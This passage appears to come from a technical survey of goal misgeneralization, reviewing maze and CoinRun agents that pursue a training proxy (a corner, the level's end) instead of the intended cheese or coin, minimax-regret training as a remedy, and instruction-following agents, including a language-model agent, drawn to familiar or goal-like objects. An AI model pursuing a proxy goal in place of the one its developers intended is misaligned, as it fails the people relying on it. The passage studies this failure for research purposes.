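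The agent ran in 10,000 random mazes. In the 5,239 that remained after excluding those with no decision square or with the cheese inside the 5×5 training region, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so it was far from ignoring the cheese and running to the corner. Agents trained with the cheese in a region of size 1 or 2 came closer to this behavior, as they did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5×5 squares at all.

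The other 28.6% of runs include some in which the agent reached neither the cheese nor the corner, so they cannot all be counted as default outcomes. The analysis recorded only whether the agent got the cheese.

Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the result from the layout of the maze. They fitted a logistic regression, which can be written as

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ − b₁d₁ − b₂d₂ − b₃d₃.

Here p is the probability that the agent reaches the cheese, and the three distances are:

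- d₁, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square;
- d₂, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- d₃, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ were all positive, so the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The model predicted the result correctly in 82.4% of the mazes kept back for checking, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has more than one goal and that its surroundings influence which one it pursues.

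Mini and colleagues believe that cheese attracts the agent more when it is visually close, even if the route to it is long. If they are right, the agent isn't simply putting a fixed value on the cheese and another on the corner, then discounting each by the time it takes to get there. Straight-line distance wouldn't matter to such an agent, only the number of steps, because a mouse can't run through walls.

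Peli Grietzer, who did the statistical work, is more cautious in a separate post. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, which makes their effects hard to separate by regression. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping d₃ from the model did not change its accuracy. Grietzer is confident that d₁ and d₂ have effects but only weakly believes that d₃ does.

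The evidence for d₂ is better because it includes an intervention. The researchers edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. This reliably made the agent less likely to head for the cheese.

The measure in these edited mazes was the probability that the agent's first move from the decision square was towards the cheese, not how often it reached the cheese. The agent picks its moves partly at random, so a longer walk gives it more chances to take a wrong turn, and it would reach the cheese less often even if its preference had not changed. Scoring only the first move avoids mistaking those wrong turns for a change of goal.

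### Redirecting the mouse from inside the network

A mouse that runs to the corner may have failed to register distant cheese, or it may have registered the cheese and gone to the corner anyway. Mini and colleagues looked for evidence in a layer about halfway through the network. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. They found 11 channels in which the active spot follows the cheese.

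To check that the agent uses this information, they replaced the activity in those 11 channels with activity recorded in a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore influence the agent largely through the position of the cheese, though given the 11%, they probably carry some other information too.

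Mini and colleagues also made a more drastic edit, setting just one of the 32,768 activations at this stage to a large positive value, as if there were cheese at the matching place in the maze. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. However, it was harder to steer to places far from the route to the corner, and it sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores cheese.

They measured the strength of this steering by the average probability of each correct move on the way to a target square:

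P = (π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t).

Here t is the number of steps on the shortest path, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the agent makes the correct move at step i. Taking the t-th root keeps long paths from scoring lower just because they are long. In 13×13 mazes with no cheese, P averaged 0.647 across all target squares after an edit to one channel and 0.695 after edits to all 11. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

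These edits seem to change where the agent registers cheese, not how much it favours cheese over the corner. Mini and colleagues also recorded the agent's internal activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference while the agent was running. The agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but in many mazes it behaved exactly as if they had hidden the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect, though it might have been expected to make the agent favour cheese more.

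Poor perception may explain some of the same agent's runs to the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports that high activity in another of its channels, 121, almost always means that the mouse must go up to reach the cheese, provided the cheese is in the training region. The signal is less reliable outside that region. If the agent depends on signals like this one, it may sometimes miss distant cheese because it can't locate it accurately. Such a run would look like a default outcome but result partly from a lack of ability.

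Packard and McGaugh answered a similar question about their rats by silencing the caudate nucleus. The equivalent for the mouse would be to remove the attraction of the corner and see whether it goes to the cheese. Mini and colleagues isolated a pattern of activity that made the mouse more likely to head for the corner when they added it. But subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there, so they had no way to remove the attraction.

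### A claim to have solved CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues announced in 2023 that they had solved goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. Their method, called ACE, lets an agent that has trained with the coin at the end of the level look at levels where the coin is elsewhere. It receives no rewards in the new levels. The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent explores 50 of the new levels, mostly by moving right, and saves what it sees in the first 50 time steps.
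2. ACE compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produces two candidate goals. One amounts to getting the coin, and the other to reaching the right-hand end.
3. A person looks at an image that scores highly under each candidate and picks the one that shows the intended goal.
4. The agent trains for another 100,000 time steps on levels with displaced coins, and its own estimate of the chosen goal serves as the reward.

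In 50,000 other levels with displaced coins, the ACE agent collected the coin 71.7% of the time, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent and 55.5% for the script that moves right. A version that skipped the person's choice and pursued the average of both candidates reached 65.4%. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a level in which the standard agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turns back for the coin. This is better evidence of a changed goal than the percentages, because an agent that only goes right would not turn back.

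The result depends on help that the original agents did not have. Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent would pursue the coin when it had never seen the coin and the end of the level apart. ACE sees the two apart before the test, and a person then identifies which one is the right goal. This may be acceptable to someone who already knows what the unusual levels will look like and can recognise the right goal in a picture, but it does not help with a conflict that nobody has anticipated. ACE is also proprietary, which makes the claim harder for others to check.

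It is also hard to judge how close 71.7% is to a solution, because the other 28.3% may include both levels in which the agent ignored the coin and levels in which it died on the way there. Armstrong and colleagues compared ACE with the standard agent and the script, but not with an agent that received real rewards for displaced coins throughout training. That comparison would have shown how many coins a competent coin-seeker can collect.

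## Gridworlds where levels that separate two goals are rare by a known amount

The smallest nonzero share of displaced coins that Langosco and colleagues tried in CoinRun was 2%. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt three of the other games as gridworlds and varied what percentage of training levels separated the two goals, from 0.001% to 10%. They also proved that ordinary training can leave an agent with the wrong goal when these levels are rare, and tested methods that make the agent practise more on levels where it falls far short of the best possible score.

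### When a level separates two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the given goal the "true goal" and the frequent goal the "proxy goal". In the simplest gridworld, the true goal is for a mouse to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is for it to reach the top left corner, where the cheese nearly always is during training.

A level θ is one maze, with its walls, its objects and the mouse's starting square. Let V(π; θ) be the return that policy π can expect in that level under the true goal, meaning the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted. Let Ṽ(π; θ) be the same quantity under the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal:

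arg max Ṽ(π; θ) ⊆ arg max V(π; θ), with both maxima taken over all policies π.

If the cheese is in the corner, the same route is shortest to both, so training in this maze doesn't penalize a mouse for seeking the corner. A maze where walls cut off the cheese is also non-distinguishing, because no policy can earn reward there.

A level is C-distinguishing when at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than C:

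V(π; θ) < max V(π′; θ) − C, for some π in arg max Ṽ(π; θ).

Suppose the cheese is 20 steps from the mouse, well away from the corner. The gridworlds discount reward by a factor of 0.999 for each step after the first, so fetching the cheese by the shortest route is worth 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns 0, so this level is C-distinguishing for any C below about 0.98.

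The phrase "at least one" makes the definition slightly broader than that of a conflict trial. Suppose the cheese blocks the only way to the corner. Taking the cheese ends the episode, so no policy can reach the corner, and every policy is optimal for the proxy goal, including one that never moves. The level is therefore distinguishing, even though a mouse heading for the corner would run into the cheese. Mini and colleagues excluded mazes like this because they have no decision square. The gridworld test set includes them, so even a mouse that pursues only the corner will sometimes collect the cheese.

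Each training level is C-distinguishing with probability α, and each deployment level with a larger probability β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this change a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. They are mainly interested in cases where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, so the two goals rarely conflict in training but nearly always do in deployment. In the tests by Langosco and colleagues where the coin or cheese never moved during training, α was 0.

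### What it costs to ignore the cheese

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels distinguish the goals. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal is optimal in the other 99% and loses at most 1 in each level that distinguishes them, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible.

Training rarely finds the best policy, so let ε be the largest shortfall in average return that it may leave. Theorem 1 shows that if α is no larger than ε, some policy within ε of the best average return in training is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, but its true return there is more than βC below the best. For example, if ε = 0.01 and every deployment level is distinguishing with C = 0.9, this policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.9 in deployment.

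The discount factor shows how small 0.01 is. A mouse that takes ten unnecessary steps on the way to the cheese loses about 1% of its reward, so ignoring the cheese in 1% of mazes lowers the average reward about as much as taking ten extra steps in every maze. Training can raise the average by a similar amount just by shortening the mouse's routes.

Theorem 1 shows only that a policy with the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal. Whether training finds that policy or a better one depends on inductive biases, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave out of the theory. When α is 0, even perfect optimisation doesn't help, because no training level penalises the proxy goal.

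### Training on the worst levels

The regret of a policy in a level is the best possible return there minus the policy's own return:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

The mouse that sat in the corner, 20 steps from cheese worth 0.98, had a regret of 0.98. Ordinary training maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. The alternative is minimax expected regret, which chooses the policy with the smallest regret on whichever mix of levels is worst for it:

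min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ).

Here Λ is any distribution over levels and G(π; Λ) is the average regret on it. In practice a second program, the adversary, selects levels to maximize the agent's regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can select only mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The mouse's average regret then rises from at most 0.01 to nearly 1, because the average no longer includes the 99% of mazes where it does well.

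Theorem 2 turns this into a guarantee. The agent can see the whole level, so some policy is optimal, with zero regret, in every level. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels the adversary could select. The deployment levels are one such mix, so the policy's return in deployment is within ε of the best. This bound doesn't depend on α or β. With ε at 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.01 in deployment, whereas Theorem 1 allowed a loss of more than 0.9.

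Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best return on every possible mix of levels must be within ε of the minimax optimum. If an imperfect adversary selects a mix whose regret is up to η below the maximum, the bound loosens to ε + η.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training on the levels where the agent's return was lowest, but the adversary mostly selected mazes where walls cut off the cheese. For most values of α, about 80% of its stored mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the mazes generated with the cheese in the corner. The agents did not learn to perform well even in familiar levels. Selecting levels by regret avoids this problem because the best possible return in an unsolvable maze is 0, so the regret is also 0.

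Theorem 2 requires that the adversary can select distinguishing levels and that the agent can train on them. Nobody has to know beforehand what the proxy goal is or which levels distinguish it, and a simulator that can generate a wide range of situations may be enough. If no distinguishing levels are available before deployment, the method cannot work. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that other approaches may then be necessary, and cite work on agents that can ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

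The reward also has to be correct in the distinguishing levels. A designer who had only seen cheese in the corner might write a program that rewards reaching the corner. A corner-seeking mouse would then have no regret in any maze, so the adversary could not expose the mistake.

The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose some levels hide the cheese behind one of two identical doors, and the mouse has time to open only one. No policy can get its worst-case regret below 0.5. By the minimax standard, a mouse with a regret of 0.5 in ordinary conflict levels would then be no worse than one with a regret of 0 there. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) explains that once the agent reaches the bound on all levels during training, the adversary samples only levels where the agent's regret can't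 fall any further. The mice in the gridworlds see the whole maze, so the experiments avoid this problem.

### The gridworlds and the training methods

Each maze is a 13×13 grid in which each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The mouse moves one square at a time, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps.

- **Cheese in the Corner.** The cheese is in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and anywhere in distinguishing ones.
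- **Cheese on a Dish.** The maze also contains a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach it. The cheese lies on the dish in non-distinguishing levels and usually elsewhere in distinguishing ones. Reaching either object ends the episode.
- **Keys and Chests.** As in the original game, each chest costs the mouse a key. Levels with 3 keys and 10 chests are roughly non-distinguishing, because collecting keys eagerly does little harm. Levels with 10 keys and 3 chests mostly distinguish the goals, because long detours for keys delay the chests.

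The comparison covered one ordinary training method and two based on regret:

- **Domain randomization** generates new levels for every update, with the chosen share α of distinguishing levels, and trains the agent on all of them.
- **Prioritized level replay (PLR)** keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It generates new levels from the same source, estimates the agent's regret in each and stores the ones where regret is highest. The agent trains only on levels from the store.
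- **ACCEL** works like PLR but also makes altered copies of stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's start. In the main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues ruled out alterations that would turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

PLR and ACCEL need an estimate of the best possible return in a level. One version uses the highest return the agent has achieved there. Another computes the exact maximum with a graph algorithm, which is feasible because the mazes are small. Every method in a given gridworld got the same number of training steps, though the regret-based runs took about twice as long because they also play levels to estimate regret.

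### How rare the conflict could be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with α at 0%, at values from 0.001% to 10%, and at 100%, then tested them on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. Training with domain randomization used roughly 1.6 million mazes in each of the cheese gridworlds, assuming each of the 256 parallel environments got one new maze per update. About 16 of those mazes would be distinguishing at an α of 0.001%, and about 16,000 at an α of 1%.

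| Gridworld | Domain randomization | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Pursued the true goal from about 10% | All succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Pursued the true goal from about 1% | Succeeded at shares where domain randomization failed |
| Keys and Chests | Pursued the true goal from about 10% | ACCEL succeeded with exact regret but did worse than domain randomization with estimated regret |

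In Cheese in the Corner, thousands of mazes with the cheese elsewhere were not enough for domain randomization. The best combination, ACCEL with exact regret, did well in all three gridworlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including 0.001%, because it could make many similar copies of a single distinguishing level in the store. The regret-based methods selected distinguishing levels more often than the generator supplied them, except in Keys and Chests with estimated regret.

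These thresholds do not transfer readily to other tasks, since even changing how the mouse's input represents the objects can shift them. The input is a stack of grids, each marking where something is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the cheese in one grid and the dish in six identical ones, which made the dish easier to learn about. When they marked the dish in only one grid, all the methods did fairly well even when conflict was rare. Adding more grids for the dish made domain randomization noticeably more likely to produce the wrong goal but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

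Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, with α at 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, because further training should reduce ε. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match what most regret-based methods achieved within 200 million.

In another experiment, the distinguishing training levels had cheese only within a limited region around the corner. Domain randomization scored low in the full test whatever the size of the region. The regret-based methods selected these levels more often and sometimes produced mice that went for cheese anywhere in the maze. Distinguishing levels with cheese near the corner can therefore teach the right goal if the agent practises on them often enough.

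### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

Proxy return in the distinguishing levels helps tell a wrong goal from a lost skill. A mouse that could no longer navigate the test mazes would score low under both goals, but the mice that missed the cheese scored high for reaching the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise scored agents on reaching the dish. They also measured true return in non-distinguishing levels, and it was high except for agents in Keys and Chests that had never trained on such levels.

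The proxy score is easiest to interpret in Cheese on a Dish, because an episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches either object. If the average true return were 0.10 and the average proxy return 0.85, for example, the mouse would have reached neither object in about 5% of episodes. This calculation doesn't work in Cheese in the Corner, because reaching the corner does not end the episode. A mouse can visit the corner first, then get the cheese and score under both goals. Where the mouse went first therefore has to be recorded separately, because it can't be worked out from average returns.

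A high proxy return shows that the mouse can plan a route through an unfamiliar maze, but not that it could locate cheese in an unusual place. The agents trained with α at 100% provide part of the missing evidence by showing that a network of this kind can learn to fetch displaced cheese. They also show how high a score to expect, which is below the maximum because walls cut off the cheese in about 7% of the distinguishing mazes in Cheese in the Corner.

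### Where the regret-based methods failed

Theorem 2 does not include the rarity of distinguishing levels, but rarity mattered a great deal in the experiments. PLR can only replay levels that the generator has already produced, so it can do nothing when α is 0 and little when α is very small. As α fell, methods with less accurate regret estimates and more limited adversaries failed sooner. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's alterations move the cheese freely, ACCEL succeeded even with α at 0, but in that version it created conflicts itself, so the agent did train on them.

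Keys and Chests exposed a weakness in estimating regret from past play. Suppose a level has three chests and the mouse has never opened more than one. The estimator takes 1 as the best possible return, so a mouse that reliably opens one chest appears to have no regret, and the level drops out of the store. The mouse is unlikely to get a high score by luck in distinguishing levels because chests are scarce there. ACCEL did even worse than PLR, apparently because it copied levels that the faulty estimate had favoured.

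The problem extends beyond this game. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues found in *No Regrets* that the approximations such methods use in practice do not correlate with regret. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) propose a new approximation that identifies difficult levels better, and combine it with a generator that receives more frequent feedback while it builds a level. This combination outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments. They aimed to improve general performance in unfamiliar levels, so it is an open question whether the combination would also correct the goal in Keys and Chests.

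Some agents that did well on average still failed when the cheese was in certain positions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one trained agent from each configuration of Cheese in the Corner and tested it in 122 versions of a single maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Agents trained with better methods or a larger α reached the cheese in more of these positions, but some still missed it in others. A test that moved the cheese to only one new position could easily miss these failures.

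An agent can also have high regret without doing harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that measuring how far an agent falls short of the best result cannot separate a disappointing outcome from a catastrophic one. They propose comparing the result with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. By that standard, a mouse that sits in the corner does no harm, because it earns 0, the same as if it were absent. The agent that Shah and colleagues tested with coloured spheres did worse than having no agent at all. The objection matters less for Theorem 2, because an agent with very low regret cannot do much worse than doing nothing if that was one of its options.

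The theorems also don't determine which goal an agent will acquire when training permits several. Brown and Young developed a way to predict this from the training history. They represent the agent by a few numbers, such as how much it values each colour and shape, and simulate how those numbers change as training rewards the agent for reaching its goal. The predictions fitted their maze agents' preferences well and generalised to kinds of training sequence that they had not used for fitting. However, each training stage had one fixed goal object, so they have not tested the method on training in which a known fraction of levels sets two goals against each other.

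## Small simulated agents that are told which goal to reach

The mice in the gridworlds had to work out their goal from rewards, whereas an agent that receives its goal as an input has the information it needs during the test. If the agent is told to "find the cheese" and competently runs to an empty corner, the instruction did not control its behavior.

That conclusion holds only if the agent can interpret the instruction. Experimenters often hold out a goal by keeping its wording out of training, so an agent that has learned to find a box may never have learned what "find something that is not a box" means.

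### Scoring one agent under two goals

Starace (2023) defines goal misgeneralization for instructed agents in a master's thesis, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*. Training has successfully taught the agent to pursue a goal c₁ in one setting. In a new setting the agent fails at c₁ and capably pursues another goal, c₂. Let M_c be a score for how well an episode achieves goal c, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent misgeneralises if, averaged over episodes in which its instruction is c₁,

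E[M_c₂ | c₁] > E[M_c₁ | c₁].

Starace places this between the two definitions introduced earlier. Langosco and colleagues wrote theirs only for reinforcement learning, while Shah and colleagues wanted theirs to cover learning systems in general.

BabyAI is an instruction-following gridworld whose code Starace adapted. Suppose an agent there is told to "go to the key", and it reaches the key in 30% of episodes and a ball in 60%. The inequality holds, but it would also hold for an agent that reached the key in 3% of episodes and the ball in 5%, and spent the rest bumping into walls. Starace tries to exclude such cases by saying that an agent capably pursues a goal only when its score for that goal is significantly higher than its scores for most other goals. This criterion sets no minimum score, so an experimenter still has to choose one.

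The experimenter also needs to try other commands, because two different kinds of agent satisfy the inequality. If the agent goes to the ball in 60% of episodes whichever object the command names, the ball is its default goal. If it goes there only when the command names the key, the instruction is controlling its behaviour, and the agent may have attached the word "key" to the wrong object.

### What an instruction leaves open

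Starace preferred instructions to rewards because they can carry more detail. A reward for reaching a coin at the end of a level fits two tasks, whereas a sentence can name the coin. Starace expressed the difference in terms of entropy, expecting that

H(reward) < H(sentence) ≤ H(task),

so that a sentence loses less of the intended task than a reward does.

H(task | sentence), the uncertainty about the task that remains once the agent has the sentence, is a better measure here than the entropy of the sentence. If people say "go to the key" half the time and "walk to the key" the other half, the choice of wording adds one bit of entropy but gives the agent no more information about the task. Even if H(task | sentence) is zero, the agent may ignore the sentence, like the robot policies of Chen and colleagues that could rely on the scene alone.

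Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied agents in a simple environment where the agent's input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and Dorn and colleagues often could not explain why an agent had picked one goal over another.

Their proposed explanation is implicit goal conditioning, in which subtle features of the environment determine the goal the agent pursues. One way to write this is to say that the agent behaves as if its goal were

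ĝ = f(o, g),

where g is the goal it received and o is what it observes. For an agent that follows its instructions, f returns g whenever g is complete. If f also depends on o, the same instruction can produce different goals in different rooms.

Suppose the input can specify a colour but not a shape, and the agent has to go to something red in a room with a red ball and a red key. Going to either object is a faithful outcome. If the agent goes to the ball whenever it starts near a wall and to the key otherwise, its starting position determines its choice in a way nobody intended. If it does the same when the input also specifies the shape, it is choosing by starting position instead of following the instruction, and some of those runs are default or other-goal outcomes. A mixture of goals is therefore evidence of unfaithful behaviour only when the input can specify which goal to pursue.

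An experimenter can test whether a feature has this effect by changing it while keeping everything else, including the instruction, the same, much as Mini and colleagues did with their edited mazes. Dorn and colleagues call their explanation an attempt. They gave it in a short paper for the 2023 NeurIPS workshop *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, which limited final reports to four pages.

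A feature that selects the goal in one agent may also have no effect in another. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* covers more than 1,000 maze agents that had no goal input. It traces their preference for colour over shape to the colour channel each agent used to detect its goal. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and retraining with a different random seed could change the preference. Researchers therefore have to check an explanation of one agent's choices on other agents trained the same way.

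### Targets to the south-west

Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, trained networks on examples in which the target was never south-west of the agent. Their benchmark, gSCAN, gives a network a command such as "walk to the small red circle" and a 6×6 grid of coloured shapes, and the network answers with a list of moves. It learns by copying the correct lists in a training set of 367,933 examples, without rewards.

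The agent starts facing east, and the demonstrations always cover the horizontal distance first. For a plain "walk" command, the moves follow from those two facts:

| Where the target is | Moves |
|---|---|
| West | Turn left twice, walk |
| South | Turn right, walk |
| South-east | Walk, turn right, walk |
| North-west | Turn left twice, walk, turn right, walk |
| South-west (held out) | Turn left twice, walk, turn left, walk |

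Training thus covered walking west and walking south, but after walking west the agent had only ever stopped or turned north.

Ruis and colleagues tested a standard network and another trained with GECA, a method that makes extra training examples by swapping phrases that occur in similar contexts. On commands and directions like those in training, the standard network got the whole sequence of moves right 97.7% of the time and the GECA network 87.6%. When the target was to the south-west, both scored 0% in every training run.

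The networks usually walked all the way west or all the way south and then failed to turn towards the target. The standard network finished in the target's row or column 63.1% of the time, and the GECA network 58.9%. An agent that stopped on a random square would do so about 31% of the time, since 11 of the 36 squares share a row or column with the target.

A network that walks to the target's column and stops is doing what it learned to do for a target due west. This is a default outcome only in the loose sense that applied to the rats that repeated their turn. But Ruis and colleagues did not sort the failures by rival goal, and they favour a different explanation. The network gives each square a weight that determines how much it contributes to the next move, and the target's square had the most weight. They conclude that the network could locate the target but could not work out how to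 reach it, which would make this a capability failure.

The stopping places are better evidence than a large weight, which doesn't prove that the target's position controlled the moves. The network could hardly have stopped in the right row or column twice as often as chance without using that position. It plans its whole route from the starting layout and gets no further view of the grid, so an experimenter could learn more by restarting it, facing east, on the square where it stopped. If that square were in the target's column, the target would now be due south, which is a familiar case. If the network then moved to the target, its goal would not be in doubt, and its earlier failure would have come from being unable to combine the two parts of the route.

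Later networks did better on gSCAN. *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) describes the only model in its comparison that generalised at all to south-west targets. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (2021), Qiu, Hu and colleagues found that a general-purpose Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, performed strongly on most of the benchmark's tests. They traced many of the remaining errors to difficulty combining parts of language, regardless of what the grid looked like.

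### Objects that training never made a target

Another gSCAN test holds out an object instead of a direction. Red squares often appeared in the training grids, but no command sent the agent to one, so they resemble the background objects in LIBERO-CF.

When the command was "red square", the standard network got the moves right 8.5% of the time, about half the 16.7% that Ruis and colleagues calculated for choosing an object at random and walking to it without error. Poor navigation alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the network walked almost perfectly on ordinary commands. Training may have taught it to favour objects that had been targets, such as red circles and blue squares. However, in 47% of the errors on red-square targets overall, the target had received more weight than any other square, so the network can't have overlooked red squares every time.

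GECA shows how much it mattered that red squares had never been targets. Its extra examples made red squares the target 83,887 times, though always under names without the colour, such as "the small square". The network trained with these examples got "red square" right 98% of the time.

Yellow squares complicate this result. They were the target 16,725 times in the original training set, also under names that left out the colour, yet the standard network averaged only 55% when the command named the colour. The standard deviation over three training runs was 39 percentage points, so a single run could have looked like near success or complete failure.

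In a third test, the standard network had never seen the word "small" used in training for circles of one size. When the command also gave the colour, the grid held two circles of that colour, and the network was right 53% of the time. Ruis and colleagues conclude that it picked one of the two at random. It had no reliable grasp of "small", but a score near chance, unlike one well below it, is not evidence that another goal was drawing it away.

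### Finding the object that is not a box

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, built a test in which the instruction names the frequent goal. An agent stands in a simulated three-dimensional room with two different objects. It earns a reward for approaching the box and keeping its gaze on it if the instruction is "find a box", and for doing the same with the other object if the instruction is "find a not box".

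The researchers divided the object words into two sets. During training, the agent received positive instructions for every word, but negated instructions only for words in the first set. They then tested negated instructions for words in the second set. In training, instructions containing these words had always sent the agent to the named object, but the test instructions required it to go to the other one.

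| Words negated in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on held-out negations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

With two objects in the room, choosing at random would score 0.50. After practising negation with six words, the agent scored below this, and Hill and colleagues confirm that it was more likely to find the named object than the correct one. For example, when told to find something that was not a pencil, it tended to find the pencil. These runs count as default outcomes because the agent could clearly reach either object and competently carried out the familiar command.

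The agent had probably not learned "not" as a separate word with its own effect. Hill and colleagues suspect that it took "not x" to mean the other objects in the small set it had practised on. It would then have no rule for choosing between two objects outside that set, and would score about 0.50 if nothing else affected its choices. Its score was lower, so naming an object must have led the agent to choose it in at least some of the trials.

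The average of 0.40 doesn't show how often the agent ignored "not" and followed the familiar command. An agent would score 0.40 if it chose at random in 80% of trials and went to the named object in the other 20%, or if it applied "not" correctly in 40% of trials and ignored it in the rest. Reporting accuracy for each word separately would help to distinguish these cases, since an agent might handle "not" well with some words and never with others. The average of 0.60 after 40 words is above chance, but it could still include words for which the agent always followed the familiar command.

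Hill and colleagues don't report how much these accuracies varied between training runs. If 0.40 came from only 100 trials, an agent choosing at random would score that low about 3% of the time. The rise to 0.78 is more convincing, and it means that the below-chance result is specific to a particular amount of practice rather than a general result of negation. Extra examples that separated the goals also helped in the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, but those in Hill and colleagues' study involved other objects, so the agent had to apply negation to words it had never seen negated.

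### When the familiar command lost

The same type of agent followed other new instructions well. In one experiment, Hill and colleagues trained it to find every object but to lift only some of them, then told it to lift the others. "Find" meant looking at an object for five time steps without lifting it, so the agent had only been trained to leave those other objects in place. It still lifted the correct object with near-perfect accuracy.

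Much of the lifting test is an agreement trial, because finding an object and lifting it both begin with a walk to the same place, and the goals diverge only when the agent arrives. With negation, they diverge from the first step because the two objects are in different parts of the room. The lifting instruction was also simpler to follow, since the agent could combine a known action with a known object, whereas "not" required it to choose the object that wasn't named.

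In another experiment, the agent learned to lift every small object but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray. It put the remaining objects in the instructed place more than 90% of the time.

The setting affected such results considerably. Hill and colleagues built a simpler version of the putting task in both the three-dimensional room and a gridworld. The agent learned to put three objects on a bed, then had to do the same with seven others that it had only lifted. They trained five agents in each setting:

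| Setting | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with the seven other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, whole grid seen from above | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Gridworld, 5×5 view centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Three-dimensional room | 0.99 | 0.63 |

With the same instructions, replacing the gridworld agent's fixed view of the whole grid with one centred on the agent removed most of the difference in accuracy between the gridworld and the room. Failing gridworld agents sometimes put the wrong object on the bed, which is an other-goal or default outcome depending on the object, and sometimes ran out of time without acting decisively, which is a capability failure. Accuracy alone would not show which of these the new view had reduced. The networks in gSCAN also receive a fixed view of the whole grid, and they might have generalised better with a view centred on the agent.

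### A key with no door

Agents built on language models already know a lot about words such as "not" and "south-west", so they don't need to learn them from a few thousand rooms. An object that looks like a goal can still distract them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a test in two gridworlds. In the first, the agent had to collect a key to get through a locked door and reach its goal, and it succeeded in every run. The second had no door, so the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs.

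The paper attributes this to a systematic influence of objects that resemble goals. Part of the 17% could be accidental, because the agent collects the key automatically when it enters the key's square. Running the same layouts with the key hidden, as Langosco and colleagues did with invisible coins, would show how often the agent's route crosses that square anyway.

The key also competes with the goal less than the corner did for the mouse, because an agent can collect the key and still reach the goal with, at most, a detour. Ending the episode when the agent reaches either one, as in Cheese on a Dish, would make the agent choose between them.

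## Robot models given a new task in a familiar scene

Small agents such as those in gSCAN can fail a new instruction because they never learned its words. A VLA starts from a network pretrained on large collections of images and text, which usually include the names of household objects. It can still fail because it learns during fine-tuning which task goes with which scene. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to measure this. The benchmark keeps LIBERO's table-top scenes but gives the robot different, feasible instructions. "CF" stands for "counterfactual", their word for an instruction that fine-tuning rarely or never paired with the scene. When a policy acts on cues in the scene instead of the instruction, they call it a vision shortcut.

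### How a scene comes to stand for a task

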